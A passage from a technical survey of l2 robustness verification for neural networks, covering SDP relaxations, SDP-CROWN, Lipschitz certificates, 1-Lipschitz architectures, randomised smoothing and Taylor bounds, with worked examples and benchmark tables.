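The new problem isn't convex, so a solver may stop at a local optimum, whose value is not a valid lower bound on the margin. The verifier therefore computes a constant and a matrix S from the multipliers that the solver attaches to the constraints. If the smallest eigenvalue of S is zero or more, the constant is a valid lower bound. If it is negative, the verifier gets a valid bound by subtracting from the constant the eigenvalue's absolute value times an upper limit on the sum of P's diagonal. A poor solution can thus make the bound less precise, but not invalid.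 After adding a column to U, the verifier can also use the eigenvector of a negative eigenvalue to improve the solution.

Chiu and Zhang call the plain method BM, after Samuel Burer and Renato Monteiro, who introduced the factorisation. BM-Full adds an interval for every hidden neuron, computed by linear programming. They ran both methods on a laptop, using 1,000 images and three MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. LP-Full in the table is a linear-programming verifier that uses the ball as its input set and the same intervals as BM-Full.

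| Training | ε | Attack upper bound | BM-Full | BM | LP-Full | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1.0 | 774 | 762 (47 s) | 757 (28 s) | 209 (8 s) | 45 |
| Adversarial | 1.5 | 471 | 411 (56 s) | 392 (20 s) | 11 (11 s) | 1 |
| Against a linear-programming bound | 1.0 | 755 | 730 (218 s) | 708 (29 s) | 411 (16 s) | 120 |
| Against a linear-programming bound | 1.5 | 505 | 391 (98 s) | 350 (23 s) | 23 (20 s) | 5 |
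| Normal | 0.3 | 916 | 911 (128 s) | 866 (21 s) | 728 (8 s) | 420 |
| Normal | 0.7 | 485 | 381 (156 s) | 187 (30 s) | 37 (19 s) | 0 |

LP-Full and BM-Full use the same intervals, so the rise from 209 to 762 certified images in the first row comes from the joint constraints. BM certified 757 of these images without any intervals, but on the normally trained network at ε = 0.7, adding intervals doubled the number of proofs. BM-Full certified at least 98% of the robust images in the first row, but its share of the attack upper bound fell to 79% in the last row. BM-Full was thousands of times slower than CROWN, which took about a hundredth of a second per image.

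In a later test, Chiu and colleagues (2025) ran BM-Full on another MNIST network with the same layers. At ε = 1.0 it verified 53% of 200 images, and attacks showed that at most 54% were robust. It took 0.3 hours per image, far longer than on the laptop. This network was the smallest of their nine and the only one on which they could run BM-Full. They describe the running time of such solvers as roughly cubic in the number of neurons and consider them impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons.

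The 53% figure is somewhat doubtful, because their 2026 paper gives an attack upper bound of only 50.5% for what it describes as the same network, radius and settings. Either the two tests differed in some way or one of the figures is wrong.

### SDP-CROWN: a new offset for the same slopes

SDP-CROWN puts the ball constraint into bound propagation without building the large matrix. At each layer of the backward pass, the verifier bounds a weighted sum Σ cᵢ·ReLU(zᵢ) from below by a linear function Σ gᵢzᵢ + h. SDP-CROWN keeps α-CROWN's slopes g but replaces its offset h, which must hold over the whole box of neuron intervals, with one that holds over a ball containing the layer's values.

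The best offset is the minimum of Σ (cᵢ·ReLU(zᵢ) − gᵢzᵢ) over the ball. Chiu and colleagues derive a lower bound on it from an SDP relaxation, which they simplify by hand until one unknown is left. The same formula also follows from a shorter argument. Let ẑ be the centre of the ball and ρ its radius. Inside the ball, ‖z − ẑ‖² − ρ² is never positive, so adding

(λ/2)·(‖z − ẑ‖² − ρ²)

with λ > 0 can only lower the function. The result has no term that mixes two neurons, so the verifier can minimise over each neuron separately. For each one, it compares the lowest value with the neuron active and the lowest value with the neuron inactive. Adding everything up gives the offset

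h = −½·[λ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖²) + (1/λ)·Σ φᵢ²],

where φᵢ = min{cᵢ − gᵢ − λẑᵢ, gᵢ + λẑᵢ, 0}.

Every positive λ gives a sound bound, so the verifier can adjust λ by gradient steps along with the slopes. The method adds one number per layer, whereas a full SDP relaxation adds a variable for every pair of neurons.

If the ball is centred at zero, the best λ has a closed form. This is Theorem 5.2 of the 2025 paper:

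Σ cᵢ·ReLU(zᵢ) ≥ Σ gᵢzᵢ − ρ·‖min{c − g, g, 0}‖₂ for every z in the ball,

with the minimum taken coordinate by coordinate. Another theorem in the paper shows that no larger offset is valid for the same slopes.

In the n-neuron example, every cᵢ is −1, every gᵢ is −½ and ρ is 1. Each coordinate of the minimum is −½, so the minimum is a vector of length √n/2. For n = 100, the offset is −5, compared with −50 for the box. The linear part −½·Σ xᵢ has a minimum of −5 over the ball. The bound is therefore −5 − 5 = −10, which equals the true minimum, and the certified radius rises from 0.018 to the true value of 0.1.

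For deeper layers, the verifier needs a ball that contains the layer's possible values, centred on the value the network computes at x. Each layer multiplies the radius by at most the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The ReLUs never increase distances. The ball stays about the same size if all the spectral norms are close to 1, but if each is 5, its radius at the fourth layer is 625ε, which is too large to be of much use.

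### Results on networks retrained for small norms

Chiu and colleagues retrained their nine networks with a penalty on the spectral norms, aiming for a Lipschitz constant of 1. They ran the verifiers on one graphics processor, using the first 200 test images for each network. The table gives verified accuracy and average time per image. The neuron counts include pixels and outputs.

| Network | Neurons | ε | Attack upper bound | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN |
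|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP | 994 | 1.0 | 54% | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 32.5% (2.5 s) |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 5,598 | 0.3 | 84.5% | 0% (17 s) | 81.5% (12 s) |
| MNIST ConvLarge | 48,858 | 0.3 | 84% | 0% (66 s) | 79.5% (88 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A | 9,326 | 24/255 | 55.5% | 7.5% (3.8 s) | 49% (12 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B | 15,876 | 24/255 | 59.5% | 0% (8.7 s) | 49.5% (16 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-C | 5,650 | 24/255 | 47% | 24.5% (5.8 s) | 42.5% (10 s) |
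| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 7,934 | 24/255 | 52.5% | 6% (4.4 s) | 43.5% (9 s) |
| CIFAR-10 ConvDeep | 9,838 | 24/255 | 50.5% | 22.5% (9.2 s) | 46% (25 s) |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 65,546 | 8/255 | 72.5% | 2.5% (47 s) | 63.5% (73 s) |

Each row uses the same network, images and radius, so the improvement over α-CROWN comes from the method. On CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, the improvement is 61 percentage points, for about 1.6 times the running time. But these networks suit a method that relies on spectral norms. Even multiplying the norms of all layers, without bound propagation, verified 47.5% on ConvLarge.

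Better intervals could not replace the new offsets. The 2025 paper uses the name LP-All for the same kind of verifier as LP-Full. LP-All finished on only three of the networks, verifying 9% of images on the MNIST MLP, 10% on MNIST ConvSmall and 24.5% on CNN-C. On CNN-C, it took 0.3 hours per image to reach the same result as α-CROWN.

The MNIST MLP is the only network that allows a direct comparison with a full SDP method, BM-Full. SDP-CROWN verified 32.5% of images and BM-Full 53%. On this network, the gap is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that SDP-CROWN comes close to the tightness of computationally demanding SDP methods. BM-Full puts all layers into one matrix and keeps the products that connect them, whereas SDP-CROWN treats each layer separately, encloses its values in a ball and uses slopes that α-CROWN computed for a box. SDP-CROWN took 2.5 seconds per image and BM-Full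 0.3 hours.

### Free slopes

Chiu and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional loss from geometric loss. SDP-CROWN's successor, affine-image SDP-CROWN, lets the slopes vary to reduce functional loss and describes each layer's values more closely to reduce geometric loss.

Poor slopes can loosen the bound, as the hundred-neuron example shows when the centre of the ball is moved to −0.5 in every coordinate. One neuron can reach 0.5 if it uses the whole radius, and spreading the radius over several neurons gives a smaller sum, so the true minimum is −0.5. Each neuron's interval runs from −1.5 to 0.5, so the upper line has a slope of 0.25.

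| Bound | Slope gᵢ | Offset h | Minimum over the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bound for the box | −0.25 | −37.5 | −27.5 |
| SDP-CROWN, same slope | −0.25 | −15 | −5 |
| SDP-CROWN formula, free slope | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

SDP-CROWN removes most of the loss but still gives a bound ten times too low. With a slope of −0.25, the offset cannot be larger, because the linear bound already touches the function at the point where every coordinate is −0.6. With a slope of 0 and λ = 1, the same formula gives the exact minimum. The 2025 paper mentions optimising the slopes directly as an option, and the 2026 method does so at every layer where it applies the new bound.

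Both versions of SDP-CROWN use the same balls on the nine retrained networks, so the difference between them comes from freeing the slopes. Verified accuracy on the MNIST MLP rose from 32.5% to 44%, which closes more than half of the gap to BM-Full's reported figure. The other eight networks gained between 2 and 4 points. CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, for example, rose from 63.5% to 66.5%. Both versions ran on a newer graphics processor, where the new one took 2 to 8 seconds per image and the old one took 2 to 39 seconds.

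### Tilted ellipsoids

A weight matrix usually turns the input ball into an ellipsoid whose axes don't line up with the neurons. Suppose two neurons have the values z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = x₁ + 0.2x₂, and the input lies in the unit ball around the origin. The two values differ by at most 0.2, so the possible pairs form a thin ellipse along the diagonal. The box given by each neuron's separate interval includes the pair (1, −1), far outside this ellipse.

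An extended version of the original SDP-CROWN replaces the ball with an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. In this example, that ellipsoid also contains (1, −1), and its area is ten times that of the true ellipse. Chiu and colleagues show that, after the axes are rescaled, the enclosing ellipsoid is too wide in its worst direction by a factor equal to the ratio of the weight matrix's largest stretch factor to its smallest, which is about 10 here. This ratio can be much larger when several neurons have almost the same weights.

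Affine-image SDP-CROWN keeps the equation z = Wx′ + b as a separate constraint, with x′ in the ball or ellipsoid of the previous layer. For the first layer of an ℓ2 problem, this describes the possible values of z exactly. In later layers, the description is only as accurate as the set from the previous layer.

To use the tilted ellipsoid, the verifier gives each neuron its own multiplier λⱼ. The argument for the offset then needs a number σ that is never smaller than

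Σⱼ λⱼ(zⱼ − ẑⱼ)²

anywhere in the set. This number takes the place of λρ² in the earlier formula. At the first layer, x′ = x + εu for some vector u of length at most 1, and the sum becomes uᵀMu with

M = ε²·Wᵀ·diag(λ)·W,

where diag(λ) is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers. The smallest valid σ is the largest eigenvalue of M. Requiring σ to be at least this large is a semidefinite constraint on a matrix with one row per input, and enforcing it exactly throughout the optimisation would bring back the cost that SDP-CROWN avoids.

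The original method in effect uses σ = ε²·‖W‖₂²·maxⱼ λⱼ, where ‖W‖₂ is the spectral norm. This is cheap but ignores the ellipsoid's direction. The new method uses a diagonal-dominance condition instead. It requires σ to be at least

Mᵢᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (lⱼ/lᵢ)·|Mᵢⱼ|

for every row i, where the scaling factors lᵢ can be any positive numbers. By Gershgorin's theorem, no eigenvalue of M can then exceed σ.

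A small matrix shows why the scaling factors help. If M has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere, its largest eigenvalue is 4.30. With equal scaling factors, the row sums are 5 and 2, so σ has to be 5. Setting l₂/l₁ to 0.303 makes both scaled sums 4.30, so σ can equal the largest eigenvalue. The condition can still be loose for other matrices because it uses absolute values, which don't account for cancellations between positive and negative entries.

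Convolutional layers suit this condition because each neuron depends on only a small window of the image. An entry of M can be nonzero only if its two pixels share a window. With windows of 4 × 4 pixels, a pixel can interact with at most 49 (7 × 7) positions, including its own, instead of all 784 positions in an MNIST image. The software computes only the entries that can be nonzero.

### Results without the small norms

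Chiu and colleagues also tested five networks not trained for a small Lipschitz constant. The products of their spectral norms range from 325 to 1,132, compared with 0.8 to 5.1 for the retrained networks. NOR in a network's name stands for normal training and Adv for adversarial training. In these tests, SDP-CROWN used ellipsoids and intervals, and the new method added the tilted ellipsoid at the first layer only.

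| Network | ε | Attack upper bound | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-small NOR | 0.15 | 98% | 3% (2.3 s) | 42% (8.4 s) | 69% (10.1 s) |
| MNIST CNN-small Adv | 0.25 | 98.5% | 0% (2.5 s) | 33% (7.8 s) | 90.5% (4.4 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-small NOR | 8/255 | 75.5% | 5% (2.3 s) | 34.5% (7.4 s) | 51.5% (21.1 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 63.5% | 0.5% (2.5 s) | 9% (8.0 s) | 39.5% (24.6 s) |
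| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 53% | 0.5% (2.5 s) | 14.5% (7.3 s) | 37.5% (20.9 s) |

α-CROWN did badly on both groups of networks, so its poor results in the earlier table were not a side effect of the retraining. SDP-CROWN's strong results, by contrast, depended heavily on it. The retrained CNN-A and the normally trained CIFAR-10 CNN-small have the same layers. SDP-CROWN reached 88% of the attack upper bound on the first but only 46% on the second, although ε was three times smaller there. MNIST shows the same pattern. Two versions of one architecture differ only in training, and SDP-CROWN reached 96% of the upper bound on retrained ConvSmall at ε = 0.3 and 43% on CNN-small NOR at half that radius.

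The increase from 9% to 39.5% on CNN-A-Adv comes from the method, since both verifiers ran on the same network at the same radius. Free slopes and the tilted ellipsoid both contributed. Chiu and colleagues compared versions of the method by their margin bounds, averaged over 20 images and all nine rival classes. On the networks without small norms, freeing the slopes improved the bounds, adding the tilted ellipsoid improved them further, and optimising the scaling factors gave the best result. On the retrained networks, the bounds hardly differed between versions, because the ball was already close to the true set.

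The new method reached between 62% and 92% of the attack upper bound on these five networks. It did best on the adversarially trained MNIST network, where it was also faster than the original SDP-CROWN. On the CIFAR-10 networks it took about three times as long.

All five networks are fairly small, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The three for CIFAR-10 have the same layers as CNN-A, which has 9,326 neurons. Chiu and colleagues ran the 65,546-neuron ConvLarge only in its retrained form, which doesn't need the tilted ellipsoid. None of the five begins with a fully connected layer, for which M would generally have no zero entries to skip.

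## Lipschitz bounds and networks built to be certified

SDP-CROWN uses the spectral norms of the weight matrices to find a ball that contains each layer's values. These norms alone also give a certificate, because they limit how fast the margin can fall as the input moves away from x.

### From a slope limit to a radius

GeoCert can use a Lipschitz constant L of the margin to order its search. The same constant gives a certificate without any search, because every input x′ satisfies

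m(x′) ≥ m(x) − L·‖x′ − x‖₂.

The certified radius is therefore m(x)/L. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses this formula for two classes. With more classes, it computes a radius for each rival class and takes the smallest.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, start from a Lipschitz constant L for the whole vector of scores. If that vector moves by a length d, the margin falls most when the correct class's score drops by d/√2 and the rival's rises by d/√2. The margin then changes by √2·d, so the certified radius is

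m(x)/(√2·L),

where m(x) is the margin over the strongest rival. An ordinary run of the network gives m(x). Once L is known, a certificate costs no more than a prediction.

The product of the layers' spectral norms is a valid L, for the same reason that it limits the growth of SDP-CROWN's balls. Chiu and colleagues call this method LipNaive and treat the last layer separately:

m(x′) ≥ m(x) − ε·‖cᵀW_N‖₂·‖W_{N−1}‖₂·…·‖W₁‖₂.

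Here c has a 1 for the correct class, a −1 for the rival class and zeros elsewhere, so cᵀW_N is the difference between two rows of the last weight matrix. Its length is at most √2·‖W_N‖₂, so this version is never worse than the general formula with the full product.

In the two-neuron network, the first weight matrix is the identity and the output weights (−1, 1) have length √2. At (0.6, 0.5), the certified radius is 0.9/√2 ≈ 0.636, which equals the true radius. At (−1, −2), both neurons are inactive and the margin is 1. The formula certifies only 0.707 there, although the nearest point of the decision boundary is (1, −2), at a distance of 2. The certified radius is too small because the formula divides by L = √2, the steepest slope of the margin anywhere, while the margin is flat around this input. Linear bounds certify every radius below 2 at this input, because they depend on which neurons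 can become active.

### A hundred neurons again

The hundred-neuron function f(x) = −Σ ReLU(xᵢ) has output weights of −1, which form a vector with ℓ2 norm 10. Since f is 0 at the origin, the Lipschitz lower bound on the unit ball centred there is −10. This equals the true minimum, whereas the linear bound was −55. The table shows the results when every coordinate of the ball's centre moves to the same new value.

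| Centre, each coordinate | True minimum | Linear bound | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −60 | −82.5 | −60 |
| 0 | −10 | −55 | −10 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −27.5 | −10 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

With the centre at −2, every coordinate is below −1 throughout the ball, so all the neurons are inactive and f is constantly 0. The linear bound is exact because every neuron is stable. The Lipschitz bound still subtracts 10, because L must hold over the whole input space, including where all hundred neurons are active.

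Both bounds are sound, so a verifier can compute both and keep the higher one. At −0.5, though, even the higher one is far from the true minimum.

### Products of norms on trained networks

The product of the layers' spectral norms can also be loose because the layers may stretch different directions. Suppose one layer multiplies x₁ by 5 and x₂ by 0.2, and the next multiplies the first neuron by 0.2 and the second by 5. Each matrix has a spectral norm of 5, so the product is 25. But together the two layers compute ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and this map never increases distances.

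LipSDP, by Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues, reduces this loss by using semidefinite programming to bound the Lipschitz constant of several layers at once. Chiu and colleagues ran it on their retrained networks, both whole and split into pairs of layers whose constants they multiplied. The times below are for computing the constant, which is needed only once per network. A dash means the computation would have taken too long.

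| Network | Attack upper bound | LipNaive | LipSDP, pairs of layers | LipSDP, whole network | SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP | 54% | 29% (0.02 s) | 29.5% (19 s) | 30.5% (62 s) | 32.5% |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 84.5% | 77.5% (0.1 s) | 78% (875 s) | 78.5% (0.9 h) | 81.5% |
| MNIST ConvLarge | 84% | 77% (1 s) | – | – | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A | 55.5% | 39% (0.2 s) | 39% (1.7 h) | – | 49% |
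| CIFAR-10 CNN-B | 59.5% | 33% (0.3 s) | – | – | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-C | 47% | 36.5% (0.2 s) | 37% (0.5 h) | 38.5% (1 h) | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 52.5% | 33% (0.2 s) | 33.5% (1.2 h) | – | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvDeep | 50.5% | 39.5% (0.3 s) | 39.5% (1.9 h) | – | 46% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 72.5% | 47.5% (1.2 s) | – | – | 63.5% |

LipNaive, which uses a single product of norms, verified more images than α-CROWN, which optimises linear bounds, on all nine networks. The margin was 12 points on CNN-C and more than 75 points on the two convolutional MNIST networks.

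LipSDP added at most two points to LipNaive, even when it handled the whole network at once. SDP-CROWN added between 2.5 and 16.5 points. This suggests that multiplying the norms separately caused little of the loss on these networks, and that more of it came from using one slope limit for all inputs.

These results depend on the training. Chiu and colleagues first trained each network normally, then trained the version with small norms to reproduce the original network's outputs. Keeping the norms small lowered accuracy. The retrained MNIST MLP classified only 79% of images correctly, compared with over 98% for the MNIST networks that Croce and colleagues trained for verifiability.

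Without such training, the product is usually far too large. Chiu and colleagues tested five networks without small norms in 2026, and the smallest product among them was 325. At ε = 8/255, a product of 325 allows the score vector to move by about 10, so an image could need a margin of up to 14 before LipNaive certified it.

A better estimate of L does not always help. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image. The margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so any valid L must be at least about 145. A network with a controlled Lipschitz constant can be certified at a radius of 0.24 for the same image. The ordinary network is not robust at that radius, so no sound verifier could certify it there.

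Precision therefore depends on both the verifier and the network. Even among the nine retrained networks, LipNaive reached from 54% to 92% of the attack upper bound. Its lead over α-CROWN on these networks is not evidence that it would lead on normally trained ones.

### Layers that preserve lengths

The product of spectral norms is most useful when every layer stretches all directions equally. Orthogonal matrices do this with a factor of 1, because they only rotate or reflect. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, which is then called 1-Lipschitz. Its certified radius is the margin divided by √2.

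Training has to keep the matrices orthogonal while it changes them. Some early networks added the penalty (β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖² to the training loss, where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The penalty pulls W towards orthogonality but does not guarantee it. Many later designs compute W from an unrestricted matrix θ, for example as exp(θ − θᵀ), where exp is the matrix exponential. Every θ then gives an orthogonal W, but training has to recompute the exponential at every step. In two dimensions, θ − θᵀ has zeros on the diagonal and the entries a and −a off it, and its exponential is a rotation by the angle a.

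LipNeXt, the network of Hu and colleagues, stores its orthogonal matrices directly. Every training step multiplies each one by the exponential of a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A. When A is small enough, I + A + A²/2 approximates the exponential well and takes far less computation. The approximation errors would add up, so the training procedure replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

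Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves lengths only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, split evenly among the four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, its CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

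ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but using it can still make the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants a loose bound. For example, |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but writing it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) requires two weight vectors of length √2, so the product is 2 and the certified radius is half the true one. Instead of ReLU, LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

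Attention, the operation at the core of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Lipschitz substitutes exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

A small Lipschitz constant isn't enough for useful certificates, because the margins may also be small. Training therefore rewards a margin above √2·L·ε. Leino and colleagues add an extra class whose score is the second-highest score plus √2·L·ε. If the predicted class still has the highest score, the prediction is certified at radius ε, so ordinary classification training with the extra class also improves certification.

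### What certification costs in accuracy

Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with earlier 1-Lipschitz networks, including AOL and BRONet. The percentages below are CIFAR-10 accuracies, first on unaltered images and then certified at three ℓ2 radii.

| Network | Parameters | Unaltered | ε = 36/255 | ε = 72/255 | ε = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
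| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt, with generated training images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Among networks trained without generated images, AOL certifies the most images at the largest radius but is the least accurate on unaltered images. The larger LipNeXt certifies more images than the smaller one at radius 36/255 but fewer at the two larger radii. Adding generated images to the training set removed this disadvantage. Brau and colleagues report that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises by about 5% with each doubling of the training set, so each further gain of this size requires twice as much data as the last.

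On ImageNet, a dataset with a thousand classes, Hu and colleagues trained one LipNeXt with two billion parameters for ε = 36/255 and another for ε = 1. The first classified 57.0% of unaltered images correctly and certified 41.2%, while the second reached 41.0% and 22.4%. Training for a radius about seven times as large therefore lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 16 points.

Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt improves certified accuracy on ImageNet by 8 points at ε = 1 and 3 points at ε = 36/255. But at 36/255, BRONet trained with generated images had already reached 40.7% with 86 million parameters. LipNeXt scored half a point higher without generated images, but with over twenty times as many parameters.

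This loss of accuracy is avoidable in theory, at least for networks with a single output. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set of inputs. The proof doesn't cover networks with several outputs or show that training will find the right weights.

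The choice of network can matter more than the choice of verifier. On the retrained ConvLarge at ε = 8/255, no verifier could certify more than 72.5%, the upper bound set by attacks. The 256-million-parameter LipNeXt certified 73.2% at 36/255, a radius 4.5 times as large, using only an ordinary forward pass. The networks are not equivalent, however, since LipNeXt has about a hundred times as many parameters.

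LipNeXt's figures don't show how precise its certificates are, because without an attack upper bound, the true robust accuracy at 36/255 could be anywhere between 73.2% and 85.0%. For two classes, a 1-Lipschitz score never exceeds the input's distance to the decision boundary, and it equals that distance if it rises at a slope of exactly 1 along the shortest path from the boundary to the input. Some researchers train networks to have this slope everywhere near the boundary, which would make the certificate exact there.

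### Certificates from inexact constants

A Lipschitz certificate is sound only if L is an upper bound. Programs often estimate spectral norms by the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose and measures how much the matrix stretches the result. These estimates approach the true value from below. For example, a matrix that doubles one coordinate and leaves the other unchanged has spectral norm 2, but starting from equal coordinates, the first two estimates are 1.58 and 1.96. A program that stopped after the first would overstate the certified radius by 26%.

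Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and co-workers found such problems when they formally verified a certifier. The reference implementation of Leino and colleagues' method had exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of the MNIST test set at ε = 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples for more images than it had left uncertified. Methods that bound the spectral norm from above avoid the error from stopping early, but rounding can still matter. LipNeXt trains in a low-precision number format, so its certificates depend on the arithmetic used throughout training as well as in the final calculation.

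### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing replaces the network with a classifier that adds Gaussian noise to the image many times and takes a majority vote. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, p_B the probability for the runner-up, and σ the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel. The vote can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

(σ/2)·(Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)),

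where Ψ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard Gaussian variable falls with probability p.

The Euclidean norm appears because Gaussian noise has no preferred direction. Moving the image by δ lowers Ψ⁻¹(p_A) by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ, and it reaches this maximum when a hyperplane perpendicular to δ separates the noisy copies classified as A from the rest. The runner-up's value can rise by at most the same amount, which gives the factor of ½. Brau and colleagues therefore treat smoothing as another way to impose a Lipschitz constant, equal to 1/σ for each transformed probability, whatever the underlying network.

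With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.32. But a program can only estimate these probabilities from samples, so the guarantee is probabilistic. Hu and colleagues write that keeping the chance of a false certificate below the usual 0.1% takes thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per image. The sample size also limits the radius. Even if the network assigns all 10,000 noisy copies to the same class, the lower bound on p_A at 99.9% confidence is 0.9993, which caps the radius at about 3.2σ.

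Smoothing certifies the majority vote, not the original network, so a user who deploys the original network gets no guarantee. Using the vote instead requires running the network many times for each prediction. Unlike the exact and approximate methods above, smoothing therefore does not verify a given network.

### Gradients and curvature

For networks with smooth activation functions, such as tanh, the slope and curvature at x can replace part of the global limit. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, give three upper bounds on a function over an ℓ2 ball. To use them for robustness, let g be the rival's score minus the correct class's, so that the network is robust if g stays negative. The largest value of g on the ball is at most

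- g(x) + L₀ε
- g(x) + ‖∇g(x)‖₂·ε + ½·L₁ε²
- g(x) + ‖∇g(x)‖₂·ε + ½·max(λ, 0)·ε² + (1/6)·L₂ε³

L₀, L₁ and L₂ are Lipschitz constants of g, its gradient and its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at x. The simplest bound is the Lipschitz certificate from the start of this section.

Suppose g(x) = −1, the gradient has length 1, λ = 2, and the constants are L₀ = 4, L₁ = 6 and L₂ = 12. The bound without derivatives certifies a radius of 0.25, the one with the gradient 0.43 and the one with the Hessian 0.5. The extra information helps only near x. The gradient bound is at least as good as the simplest one if

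ε ≤ 2(L₀ − ‖∇g(x)‖₂)/L₁,

and the Hessian bound is at least as good as the gradient bound if

ε ≤ 3(L₁ − max(λ, 0))/L₂.

Both limits are 1 in this example. At ε = 2, the order reverses and the simplest bound is the best, although none proves robustness. A verifier can compute all three and keep the lowest. The derivative bounds do not apply to ReLU networks because their gradient jumps at activation hyperplanes and so has no Lipschitz constant.

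Entesari and Fazlyab call their method HiTaB. Its new part is a way to compute L₂ for a deep network, which works through the layers and combines bounds on their slopes, curvatures and changes in curvature. They tested HiTaB on a simulated quadrotor's controller, a network with six inputs and two hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons. The task was to enclose the states the quadrotor could reach, by splitting boxes of starting states until the bounds were within a set tolerance.

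| Tolerance | Boxes, gradient bound | Boxes, HiTaB | Time, gradient bound | Time, HiTaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 908,000 | 119,700 | 320 s | 109 s |
| 0.001 | 1,613,000 | 434,800 | 555 s | 531 s |

HiTaB needed far fewer boxes, but each took about three times as long because of the Hessian. At the stricter tolerance, it reduced the running time by only 4%. These are ℓ∞ results for a small controller, so they don't show how well the Hessian bound would certify ℓ2 robustness for an image classifier.

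### Methods for which the ball is easier

A certificate based on an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant L fits an ℓ2 ball exactly but loses precision on a box. The certified ball must contain the box's corners, so the largest box it covers has a half-width of m(x)/(L·√n), where m(x) is the margin at x and n is the input dimension. In the box versions of Entesari and Fazlyab's bounds, the L₀ term grows by a factor of √n and the L₁ term by a factor of n at the same ε.

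A verifier could use Lipschitz constants for the ℓ∞ norm instead, but far fewer linear layers preserve ℓ∞ length. The only square matrices that do so are those that reorder coordinates and flip signs, whereas every orthogonal matrix preserves ℓ2 length. For example, rotating (1, 1) by 45 degrees gives (0, √2), which raises its ℓ∞ length from 1 to about 1.41. The orthogonal matrices used to build 1-Lipschitz networks for ℓ2 therefore do not guarantee an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of 1.

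ℓ2 is the harder norm for constraint solvers and bound propagation, which have difficulty with the ℓ2 ball, but Lipschitz certificates, Gaussian smoothing and these curvature bounds take their simplest form in ℓ2. In 2026 Chiu and colleagues called tight and scalable ℓ2 verification an open challenge, but they excepted networks trained for a small Lipschitz constant. The difficulty they describe arises when the verifier has to handle a network that was not trained to be certified.

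## Branch and bound: making an approximate verifier complete

When a linear bound is too low to prove robustness, the verifier can split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. Mixed-integer solvers also do this, but they solve a convex program for every case, which is much slower than bound propagation on a graphics processor. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports a speedup of two to three orders of magnitude over giving the whole problem to a standard solver.

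### Splits and false alarms

The verifier picks an unstable neuron, whose value before the ReLU is z. It bounds the margin separately for inputs with z ≥ 0, where the ReLU changes nothing, and for inputs with z < 0, where the ReLU outputs zero. If the bound for a case is positive, that case is finished. Otherwise, the verifier runs the network on the input at which the linear bound is lowest. If the network misclassifies this input, it is an adversarial example and the verifier stops. If not, the verifier splits the case on another neuron.

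The cases form a tree with the whole ball at its root. The leaves are the cases that the verifier doesn't split further. The network is robust on the ball if the bound is positive in every leaf.

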